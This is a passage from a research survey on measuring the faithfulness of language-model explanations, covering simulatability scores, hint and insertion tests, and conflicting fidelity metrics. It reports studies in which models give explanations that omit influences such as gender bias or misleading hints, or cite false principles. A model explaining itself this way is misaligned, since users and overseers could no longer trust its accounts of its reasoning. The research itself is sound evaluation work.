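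Explanations raised the participants' average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy increased only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could well be due to chance. Hong and Roth's abstract makes the result sound stronger by reporting consistent improvements for people. The rise in confidence is a concern because accuracy hardly improved.

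The results also depended on the kind of related question. When the question added facts to the original, accuracy rose from 76 to 82 percent. When it changed an assumption, for instance by replacing a king with a president, accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy fell from 56 to 54 percent on questions that GPT-3.5 had written.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led participants to change a correct prediction. One explanation compared the work of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

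Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied the reasoning that some language models write before they answer. They took solutions to school mathematics problems written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 and deleted earlier sentences one at a time to see whether the model's next sentence changed. This gave them a known answer for which earlier sentences had influenced the next one.

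Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a model's reasoning so far, its next sentence, and the sentence it wrote instead when one earlier sentence was deleted. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences had caused the change by being deleted. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40 percent of the time.

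This is strong evidence that readers cannot tell how one sentence of such a text affects the next, but it does not show that they misunderstand the solution. In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the next sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." A remark about breaking the problem down step by step had influenced it, not the sentence that gave the distance. When the remark was deleted, the model started the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. A reader who picked the sentence with the distance would still have correctly identified where the number came from.

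## Testing the explanations that language models write about themselves

A prose explanation is hard to test by deleting words from the input. Tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency need a list of input words to remove or keep. Highlighting provides this list, but prose doesn't, because it can use words and ideas that appear nowhere in the input (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives "unstable employment" as the reason. The application lists three jobs in two years but doesn't contain the word "unstable". A tester could delete the three jobs, but would then be testing their own reading of the explanation.

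Comparing a model's explanation with one that a person wrote, or with passages that a person marked, only shows whether the model gave a reason that people expect. Researchers therefore change the input and check whether the explanation fits the model's new output.

### Hidden hints, inserted words and altered questions

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues used cues in prompts to push a model towards a particular answer, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the cues. For example, a user might add "I think the answer is B" to a medical question. If the model answers A without the remark and B with it, the remark changed the answer, and an explanation that gives only medical reasons for B omits the remark's effect.

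An explanation that mentions the hint passes the test for that hint, but it may still omit other influences. The test also gives no result when the model ignores the hint, which happens more often as models improve.

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to suggest words that would change a model's answer when inserted into the input. They also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. If the answer changed and the new explanation contained none of the inserted words, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

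In one example, the model had to say whether "A tall person in a suit" followed from a description of a musician in a black suit. It answered that the description neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person".

The tests covered four versions of T5, a small language model, on three datasets: e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE. In ComVE, the model picks which of two sentences contradicts common sense. For each dataset, the table shows the percentage of failures for the version that failed most often.

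| Dataset | Answer changed | Insertion missing from explanation, when answer changed | Failures among all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3 | 55.0 | 37.0 |
| CoS-E | 67.5 | 87.5 | 59.0 |
| ComVE | 61.8 | 84.0 | 51.9 |

The last column is the product of the other two. Because the search targeted inputs that would expose a failure, this figure is not an overall rate of false explanations. An insertion can also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely more on another word, and an explanation that mentions that word might then be correct. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not measure them. They checked 800 explanations by hand and found none that paraphrased the inserted words.

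Passing this test proves little, because an explanation that copied the whole input would always contain the inserted word. Researchers still use the test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) applied it with 20 insertions per example, written by a GPT model.

Atanasova and colleagues also adapted sufficiency to prose explanations by building a new input from the stated reasons. One model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". Given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as the two sentences, it answered that the second followed from the first, which contradicts its explanation. The researchers could build such inputs for only 39 to 45 percent of the e-SNLI examples, because the method relies on stock phrases. Between 8 and 10 percent of all e-SNLI examples failed, compared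 with 23 to 40 percent on ComVE. An explanation that passes gives enough reasons for the answer, though the model may have used others.

Both tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they may measure self-consistency rather than fidelity. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) takes its title from this distinction.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use a model's explanation to predict its answers to related questions. When GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, it answered yes and explained that people in Morocco do not often eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer yes about pork belly too, but it answered no.

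For each explanation of a yes/no answer, language models wrote ten related questions. People then decided which answer, if any, followed from the explanation. The precision of an explanation is

precision = questions on which the model gave the implied answer / questions with an implied answer.

If an explanation implies answers to eight of the ten questions and the model gives six of those answers, precision is 75 percent. Precision averaged about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4. To check that precision would drop for bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made models justify answers the models had rejected, and it fell from 83 to 38 percent. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01 to 0.02).

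High precision means that the model's answers to related questions agree with its explanation. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have predicted those answers without the explanation, so high precision does not show that the explanation was needed. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the test to longer answers by checking whether they contain the information that an observer would expect.

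### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added a comparison without explanations and used language models as the observers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test reads a description, for example of a patient, answers a yes/no question about it and explains the answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar description from the same dataset, usually one that differs in one or two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
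3. An observer sees the original description, the model's answer and the similar description. It predicts how the model will answer for the similar one, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. The model under test answers the question for the similar description, so the researchers can score both predictions.

Their score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

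where A is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the observers were right 74.0 percent of the time without explanations and 81.4 percent with them. The gain was 7.4 points out of a possible 26.0, so NSG is 7.4/26.0, or 28 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they made predictions worse overall.

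NSG is a net figure, so explanations that correct 100 wrong predictions and make 26 right ones wrong get the same score as explanations that correct 74 and make none wrong.

Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of descriptions from each of seven datasets. Six were tables of facts about people, which they turned into text. The questions for these were whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer would return, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, and how a bank's marketing campaign would turn out. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about which group of pedestrians a vehicle should hit. Random insertions and machine-written edits can produce incoherent text or, in medicine, descriptions of impossible patients, and using real cases avoids this.

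The 18 models ranged from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to the leading models at the start of 2026. Explanations helped the observers predict the behavior of all of them. The table shows results for a selection of the models, as percentages averaged over five observers.

| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
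| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The small Gemma 3 4B had the highest score of all 18 models. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more time to reason made little difference to their scores.

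NSG varied widely between tasks, averaging 42.8 percent on diabetes but 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where all four Gemma models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent, which means an observer would have done better without its explanations.

Models score below 100 percent partly because they can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated the score of an imaginary observer that always knew the model's most likely answer. The observer would score 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B, while the models' measured scores were 34.9 and 35.6 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of each model's gap to 100 percent.

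The score also depends on the observer. Accuracy rose from 77.9 to 83.2 percent with GPT-5 mini as the observer, closing about 24 percent of the gap to perfect prediction, and from 65.0 to 76.9 percent with Qwen 3 32B, closing 34 percent. Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain therefore does not make scores from different observers comparable, although the observers largely agreed on how to rank the 18 models.

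Some of the gain came from all five observers less often predicting a change in the answer when there was none. For example, when the model under test gave the same answer to both descriptions, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8 percent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 percent with it. An explanation might reduce this error just by making the original answer sound firm, even if the reasons in it were false.

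### Explanations borrowed from another model

To find out whether any sensible explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models of each family and excluded observers from the family that wrote the explanation. The resulting NSG scores, in percent, were:

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
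|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

Self-explanations scored higher than borrowed explanations in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But the borrowed explanations achieved between 88 and 95 percent of the same score, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply without access to the first model's workings. An NSG of 35 percent therefore does not measure how much a model reveals about itself.

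One example shows where the difference comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's focused on a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The employee in the similar case had been at the company longer and was better educated, and the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Sonnet's.

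Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the models' advantage could come from the reasoning they write before answering, but the Gemma models write no such reasoning and still had an advantage. The advantage could also come from a model's stable opinions about a subject. If GPT-5.2 generally treats length of service as important, this will affect both its predictions and anything it writes about staff turnover. Its explanation would then be informative even if it could not observe how it reached a particular answer.

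### Reasons that explanations leave out

Other studies have found influences that self-explanations omit. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. The explanations often cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

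Their method measures such omissions for every concept in a question. A second language model lists the concepts, such as age and gender, and rewrites the question with one of them changed. The effect of a concept is the distance between the model's answers to the rewritten question and to the original,

effect = Σ p′(y) · ln(p′(y) / p(y)),

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, p′(y) is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over the possible answers. If a concept has several alternative values, the method averages the effects. In the nursing example, the probability of choosing the older candidate rose from 0.26 to 0.70, so the effect of gender is

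0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42.

The fidelity score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason. It is 1 when explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects. Suppose that skills had an effect of 0.10 and age 0.02, and that the explanations cited skills 84 percent of the time, age 67 percent and gender never. The correlation would be −0.93, because the explanations omit gender, the concept with the largest effect. Each question has so few concepts that a single correlation is unreliable, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information from all the questions in a dataset.

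They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the explanations hid the influence of social bias and safety measures. On medical questions, they misrepresented which evidence had affected the answer. The method gives users more to act on than a single score does. For example, someone who knows that a model's explanations hide the influence of gender can avoid using the model to compare men and women. However, the method changes one concept at a time, so it can miss a factor that matters only in combination with another. It also relies on the second model to edit questions sensibly, and Mayne and colleagues found that the method produced medically inconsistent patient cases when they applied it to their breast cancer data.

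Newer models still fail to mention hints that influenced their answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave exam questions with misleading hints to 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In 10,506 cases, a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8 percent of these cases, and the answer did not acknowledge it in more than half.

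The type of hint made a large difference. When the hint was a professor's opinion, both the reasoning and the answer acknowledged it in 58.8 percent of cases. Models also differed widely. Reasoning and answer diverged in 94.7 percent of cases for Step-3.5-Flash but only 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. These figures come from a keyword search and are approximate. Two automatic ways of judging the reasoning texts in the study gave overall fidelity rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent.

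Mayne and colleagues also found false reasons in models' explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

An explanation counts as "highly misleading" if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate was between 6 and 9 percent for the leading models listed and 15 percent for the smallest Qwen model. The term is a little too strong, because the observers need not have been right before they read the explanation. Some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

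### How an explanation can help and still hide a reason

An explanation can improve most predictions while omitting something important. Suppose that an observer predicts a model's choices in 100 altered versions of the nursing question. The changes concern skills or experience in 90 versions and gender in the other 10, and the explanation mentions only skills and experience. The numbers of correct predictions might be:

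| Change | Versions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills or experience | 90 | 62 | 80 |
| Gender | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 67 | 82 |

NSG would be 15/33, or 45 percent, which is higher than the overall score of any of the 18 models. Yet the explanation omits the influence of gender and makes predictions about it worse, so a test of gender alone would give −60 percent. An explanation can therefore have a high average score despite a serious omission if few of the altered cases involve the omitted factor.

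The studies also test models in different situations. Mayne and colleagues used cases without misleading hints, so a model's tendency to hide hints does not lower its NSG score. Young counted only cases where a hint had led the model to a wrong answer, so the percentages describe failures under pressure, not everyday use. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how fidelity in ordinary cases relates to fidelity when a model has a motive to conceal its reasons.

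Social bias did not always lead to misleading explanations. In the income data, changing education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, but changing race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues therefore attribute most failures in their data to the difficulty of describing how the relevant facts combine. The nursing example is consistent with this, since it concerns an older model and a question that invites a biased choice.

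The two kinds of text a reasoning model writes seem to have different strengths. For the Qwen models, observers predicted better from the final explanation than from the reasoning. The reasoning was 5.4 times as long, and only the explanation was written in response to a request for the important features. In Young's study, however, the reasoning was more likely to reveal a hint. A short explanation focused on the facts of a case is useful for predicting a similar case, but it can easily leave out a remark in the prompt unrelated to those facts.

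### Language models as observers

Three of the five observers in the NSG study each made predictions for about 122,000 pairs of descriptions, far more than people could be paid to make. Other researchers can also rerun the same observers with the same prompts. The ranking of the 18 models barely changed when Mayne and colleagues left out any one observer. But an observer trained on much of the internet may predict an answer without using the explanation.

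Poché and colleagues measured this with text classifiers, using equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified texts. An observer that always gave the true label would therefore match the classifier on half of them. Yet in several datasets, some observers that knew only the class names matched it on more than 70 percent. Even an observer that matched the classifier on every correctly classified text would have to share 40 percent of its errors to reach 70 percent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

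Adding explanations changed few predictions, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. In one test, observers predicted how a classifier sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method described a feature relevant to "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the label. The average score was 71.2 percent with both methods. Explanations helped most on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. Explicitly telling the observers to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

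Hiding the class names does not solve the problem. If the observer sees only "Class 0" and "Class 1", it cannot use its knowledge of dentists and surgeons until it works out which class is which. Poché and colleagues tested a worthless explanation that only revealed the name behind each number, and it scored higher than every real method based on concepts. They recommend including such an explanation as a comparison, testing more of the cases the classifier gets wrong, and using several observers. Their observers had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason before answering, so stronger observers may make better use of explanations.

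NSG partly avoids this problem because it subtracts what an observer can predict without the explanation, but it still counts gains from general knowledge that the explanation adds. If a self-explanation says that a certain kind of chest pain suggests heart disease, the observer may predict better from that fact alone. Borrowed explanations can supply the same knowledge, so self-explanations' advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points over them is better evidence of self-knowledge than the full score.

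In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) warn that this confusion is especially likely with familiar tables of data. They tested explanations on programs trained to play the survival game Crafter with unusual goals, such as hoarding items or avoiding fights, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to predict what the programs will do. A language model read an explanation and wrote five predictions of what the program would do after specific changes to the game. The researchers ran the program to check these predictions.

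When a language model wrote explanations without any special procedure, they scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14 percent of the predictions an observer based on them were right. The figure rose to 46 percent when the model first tested its claims on the program it was explaining and removed those that failed. There were only 41 scenarios, and the model was explaining another program rather than itself. Explanations that make simple claims also get easier tests, because the observer bases its predictions on those claims.

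Even a model observer that uses the explanation may not read it as a person would. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.49 versus 0.50), but the task was only to decide whether an answer followed logically from an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting the most important evidence as fluent prose hardly helped a model observer, while presenting whole sentences of evidence in a fixed template helped more.

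In the study by Hong and Roth, explanations raised the accuracy of human participants by only two percentage points, compared with average gains of about 31 points for a weaker model observer and 15 for a stronger one. The comparison is not exact, because the models judged explanations from three language models and the people judged only a sample from GPT-4. The models could also decline to predict, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. Even on the questions that people also answered, the model observer made the same prediction as the person only about 60 percent of the time, with or without explanations, while random yes-or-no guesses would match about half the time.

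## What to do when fidelity scores disagree

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses two fidelity scores to rank four methods' explanations of why a neural network labels the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" positive. On sufficiency, word omission, which scores each word by the effect of deleting it, came first and LIME came last. On the other score, the two swapped places.

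Sufficiency is the fall in the label's probability when only the highlighted words remain, here averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. For the other score, the tester deletes words in order of importance until the label changes:

flip fraction = k / n,

where k is the smallest number of top-ranked words whose deletion changes the label and n is the number of words in the text. If the label never changes, the flip fraction is 1. Low values are good on both scores.

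An invented classifier shows how the two scores can conflict. It gives a text a 0.9 probability of being positive if it contains "amazingly", or both "understands" and "well", and a probability of 0.2 otherwise. For the nine-word example sentence, the five percentages round up to 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5 words.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Top five words, in order | amazingly, a, the, medium, understands | understands, amazingly, a, the, medium |
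| Sufficiency | 0 | (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.42 |
| Flip fraction | 5/9 = 0.56 | 2/9 = 0.22 |

Explanation A scores better on sufficiency because "amazingly" is enough to keep the label. Explanation B scores better on the flip fraction because the label changes once "understands" and "amazingly" are both removed. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, and the flip fraction doesn't count changes in probability that leave the label the same.

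The example from Chan and colleagues is a single sentence, so it does not show how often such reversals happen. But *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2022), which proposes two further criteria, also reports that conclusions about fidelity can vary substantially depending on how fidelity is defined.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that fidelity tests for language models rely on three assumptions. They did not argue that the assumptions are true, and each has simple counterexamples.

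The model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, does not always hold. Suppose that two programs label a review positive if it contains at least two of the words "superb", "moving" and "funny". One program counts all three words. The other looks for "superb", then "moving", and stops if it finds both. They agree on every possible review, yet for a review with all three words, an explanation that includes "funny" is true only of the program that counts. If the assumption held, a method that gave different explanations for two models with the same predictions would have to be wrong about one of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter, for instance, trained networks to imitate another network's predictions while producing different attention weights.

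According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of similar cases should therefore look alike. Lopardo and Garreau built a classifier that is a counterexample. It labels a text positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". "The food was good" and "the food was not bad" are thus both positive, but because of different words, so a test that required similar explanations would penalise the correct ones. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such tests are hard to apply to language, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as the brightness of a pixel can.

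Deletion tests rely on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. But in "not bad acting", the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is present, so no single score for "bad" describes both cases.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers will always be able to find a counterexample to an explanation method. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of similar inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

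But measuring degrees of fidelity requires a scale, and two such scales, sufficiency and the flip fraction, can rank explanations in opposite orders. Both involve deleting words and depend on the linearity assumption, so the three assumptions do not explain why they conflict.

### One formula for eight scores

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a more detailed account. They rewrote eight existing scores in a common form:

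fidelity of explanation e = A [ ℓ(x, x′) ], with x′ drawn from ν.

Here x is the original input, and the other symbols stand for choices that the designer of a score has to make:

- ν (the comparisons) determines which altered inputs x′ the tester runs through the model.
- ℓ (the assessment) determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- A (the aggregation) determines how to combine the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them.

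The tester may not use the model's outputs to pick convenient comparisons, and the assessment may use only the model's scores for x and x′. The rewritten version of a score must rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. These rules exclude ROAR, which involves retraining the model. The flip fraction is not among the eight scores either.

Sufficiency and a score called infidelity show how the form works. Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity in 2019. It is the average squared error when an explanation's word scores are used to predict how much the model's score will fall when words are deleted. For example, if an explanation gives "superb" a score of 0.3, deleting "superb" should lower the model's score by 0.3. In the table, s is the model's score for its label, and the signs are set so that higher is better.

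| | Sufficiency | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | One text, with only the highlighted words | Many randomly altered inputs |
| Assessment | s(x′) − s(x) | −(actual fall in s − predicted fall)² |
| Aggregation | None needed, as there is one comparison | Average |

Sufficiency depends only on which words an explanation highlights, while infidelity depends on the exact size of every word's score. An explanation could therefore highlight the right words and still do poorly on infidelity because its word scores are too large.

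Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the rankings of the other two. Their example is a model with four input features, which you can think of as words. With all four present, the model's score is 20. Removing only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two features with the highest scores count as highlighted.

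| Scores given to the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure of fidelity. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature, so its infidelity is zero. But when only its two highest-ranked features are present, the model's score is 1 out of 20, so the explanation has the worst sufficiency of the three. The model isn't behaving strangely, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

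### Where the disagreement comes from

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why fidelity scores disagree. People may define fidelity differently. One person might require the model's internal computation to use the reasons given, while another might require only that removing those reasons lowers the model's score. People may also share a general definition but specify its details differently. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use procedures with different errors, such as two ways of approximating the same set of altered texts.

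They attribute the differences between the eight scores mainly to the details of each score. All eight share a standard of accuracy, since each compares a claim about the model with the model's outputs. Each rewritten score also reproduces its original's rankings exactly, so the scores differ because they measure different quantities, not because some are measured less accurately.

Whatever the formula, an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and highlighted words do not state one. Highlighting "superb" and "moving" may mean that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is incompletely specified. The term requires the claim to be true of the model but leaves open what the claim is, which altered inputs it covers and how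 strictly it must hold.

This second argument is stronger. All eight scores were found to share a standard partly because the formula admits only scores based on the model's outputs. Anyone who thinks fidelity concerns the model's internal workings would use a test that the formula excludes. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature attributions and rationales for prediction models, and they accept that the three sources can occur together.

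Measurement error is also a larger problem in practice than Shanklin and colleagues' examples suggest. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words instead of deleting them, one set of explanations went from scoring far better than random words to scoring worse, although the claim being tested was the same. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how features are removed may or may not count as measurement error, depending on the setting.

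### Testing the scores on known cases

Another approach is to test the scores themselves on pairs of explanations in which one is known to be better. Chan and colleagues call the share of pairs that a score ranks correctly its diagnosticity, which would be 50 percent for guessing.

Chan and colleagues paired explanations from LIME, word omission and gradient methods with random word scores. They assumed that the real explanation would nearly always be better, and proved that if this is true of each pair with a probability above 1 − ε, the error in diagnosticity is less than ε. They compared six fidelity scores on two kinds of network and three datasets. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the highest diagnosticity and needed fewer runs of the model than the others. The flip fraction and a cruder score, based on whether deleting the top word changes the label, did worst.

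This is a reason to prefer sufficiency to the flip fraction in general, but it doesn't show which score was right about LIME, because telling a real explanation from noise is much easier than ranking two real ones. The assumption about random scores is also doubtful for some models, since Basu and Chakraborty found many explanations that did no better than random words.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) obtained better-founded pairs of true and false prose explanations by changing the facts a model relies on. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a true explanation of the first copy's answer and a false explanation of the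 second's. For the first copy's answer, a good fidelity score should rank "Rihanna is a researcher" above "Rihanna is a lawyer".

They built such pairs for checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps. In the main experiments they made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves so that each would mention the edited fact. The scores in the table apply to reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Four of them measure how much the answer's probability changes when this reasoning is cut short, replaced with dots, given an added mistake or partly paraphrased. The fifth, CC-SHAP, measures whether the same input words influence both the answer and the explanation. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each score ranked correctly, first for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) and then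 for Gemma 2 (9 billion).

| Score | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 75 / 42 | 50 / 30 | 47 / 29 | 49 / 47 |
| Dots | 82 / 28 | 55 / 55 | 43 / 27 | 52 / 47 |
| Added mistake | 49 / 41 | 58 / 60 | 58 / 42 | 44 / 55 |
| Paraphrase | 56 / 56 | 56 / 51 | 61 / 58 | 51 / 54 |
| CC-SHAP | 56 / 60 | 32 / 94 | 54 / 51 | 49 / 54 |

No score did well in every test. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, beating chance significantly in five of its eight results, but never by more than 11 points. Replacing the reasoning with dots ranked 82 percent of the fact-checking pairs correctly for Qwen but only 28 percent for Gemma, so for Gemma it usually gave the false explanation the better score. Larger Qwen models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, did not produce consistently better results.

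The four columns are not equally reliable. To check whether the edits had worked, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether each model predicted the supposedly true explanation better than the false one. The models nearly always did so for facts, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The "known" answers in the analogy column may therefore often be wrong, so CC-SHAP's 94 and 32 percent there mean little. There are only 200 questions that need several steps, so a score would have to rank about 57 percent of those pairs correctly to be clearly better than chance.

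Two other scores in the study, both for explanations written after the answer, ranked at most 8 percent of pairs correctly. This is much worse than guessing because the scores have only a few possible values, so the two explanations in a pair often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The same rule exaggerates the advantage of graded scores over yes/no versions. With dots, the yes/no version ranked 0.8 percent of the fact-checking pairs correctly, compared with 82 percent for the graded one.

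The test may also be unfair to scores based on damaged reasoning, which measure how much the answer depends on the written text. If a model reads "Rihanna is a lawyer" before it answers, that sentence supports "no" just as well as "Rihanna is a researcher" does. Damaging either sentence could have the same effect on the answer, even though only one matches what the model was told. A score can therefore do poorly because it measures a different claim, the problem Shanklin and colleagues describe.

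Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) also built cases with a known answer. Sun, whose thesis covers both efforts, notes that such ground truth is still specific to particular tasks and ways of altering the model.

### Whether gains on one score carry over to others

A chapter of Sun's thesis takes a different approach, which needs no known answers. If several scores measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a procedure called FaithMATE:

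1. A model writes several pieces of reasoning for each question.
2. One fidelity score ranks them.
3. The researchers train the model on the highest-ranked reasoning, in some runs also teaching it to avoid the lowest-ranked.
4. They measure the trained model on all the scores.

They used three models with 4 to 8 billion weights and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science (OpenBookQA) and one on logic (LogiQA). They calculated the five scores in the table above and a sixth that involves changing the model instead of the text. For the sixth, researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge in a single step of its reasoning and check whether its answer changes.

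Among the four scores based on damaged or reworded reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If the scores were unrelated, chance would produce about 36 improvements in each set. Training on the unlearning score improved the text-based scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions.

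The clearest conflict was that training on the added-mistake score made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same after a harmless change, and does well on the other three scores if its answer changes after a harmful one. The conflict probably arises because a model that becomes more sensitive to its written reasoning may react to both kinds of change. When Sun and colleagues merged two trained versions of Llama 3.1, the score for cutting the reasoning short rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while the paraphrasing score, which should be near zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04.

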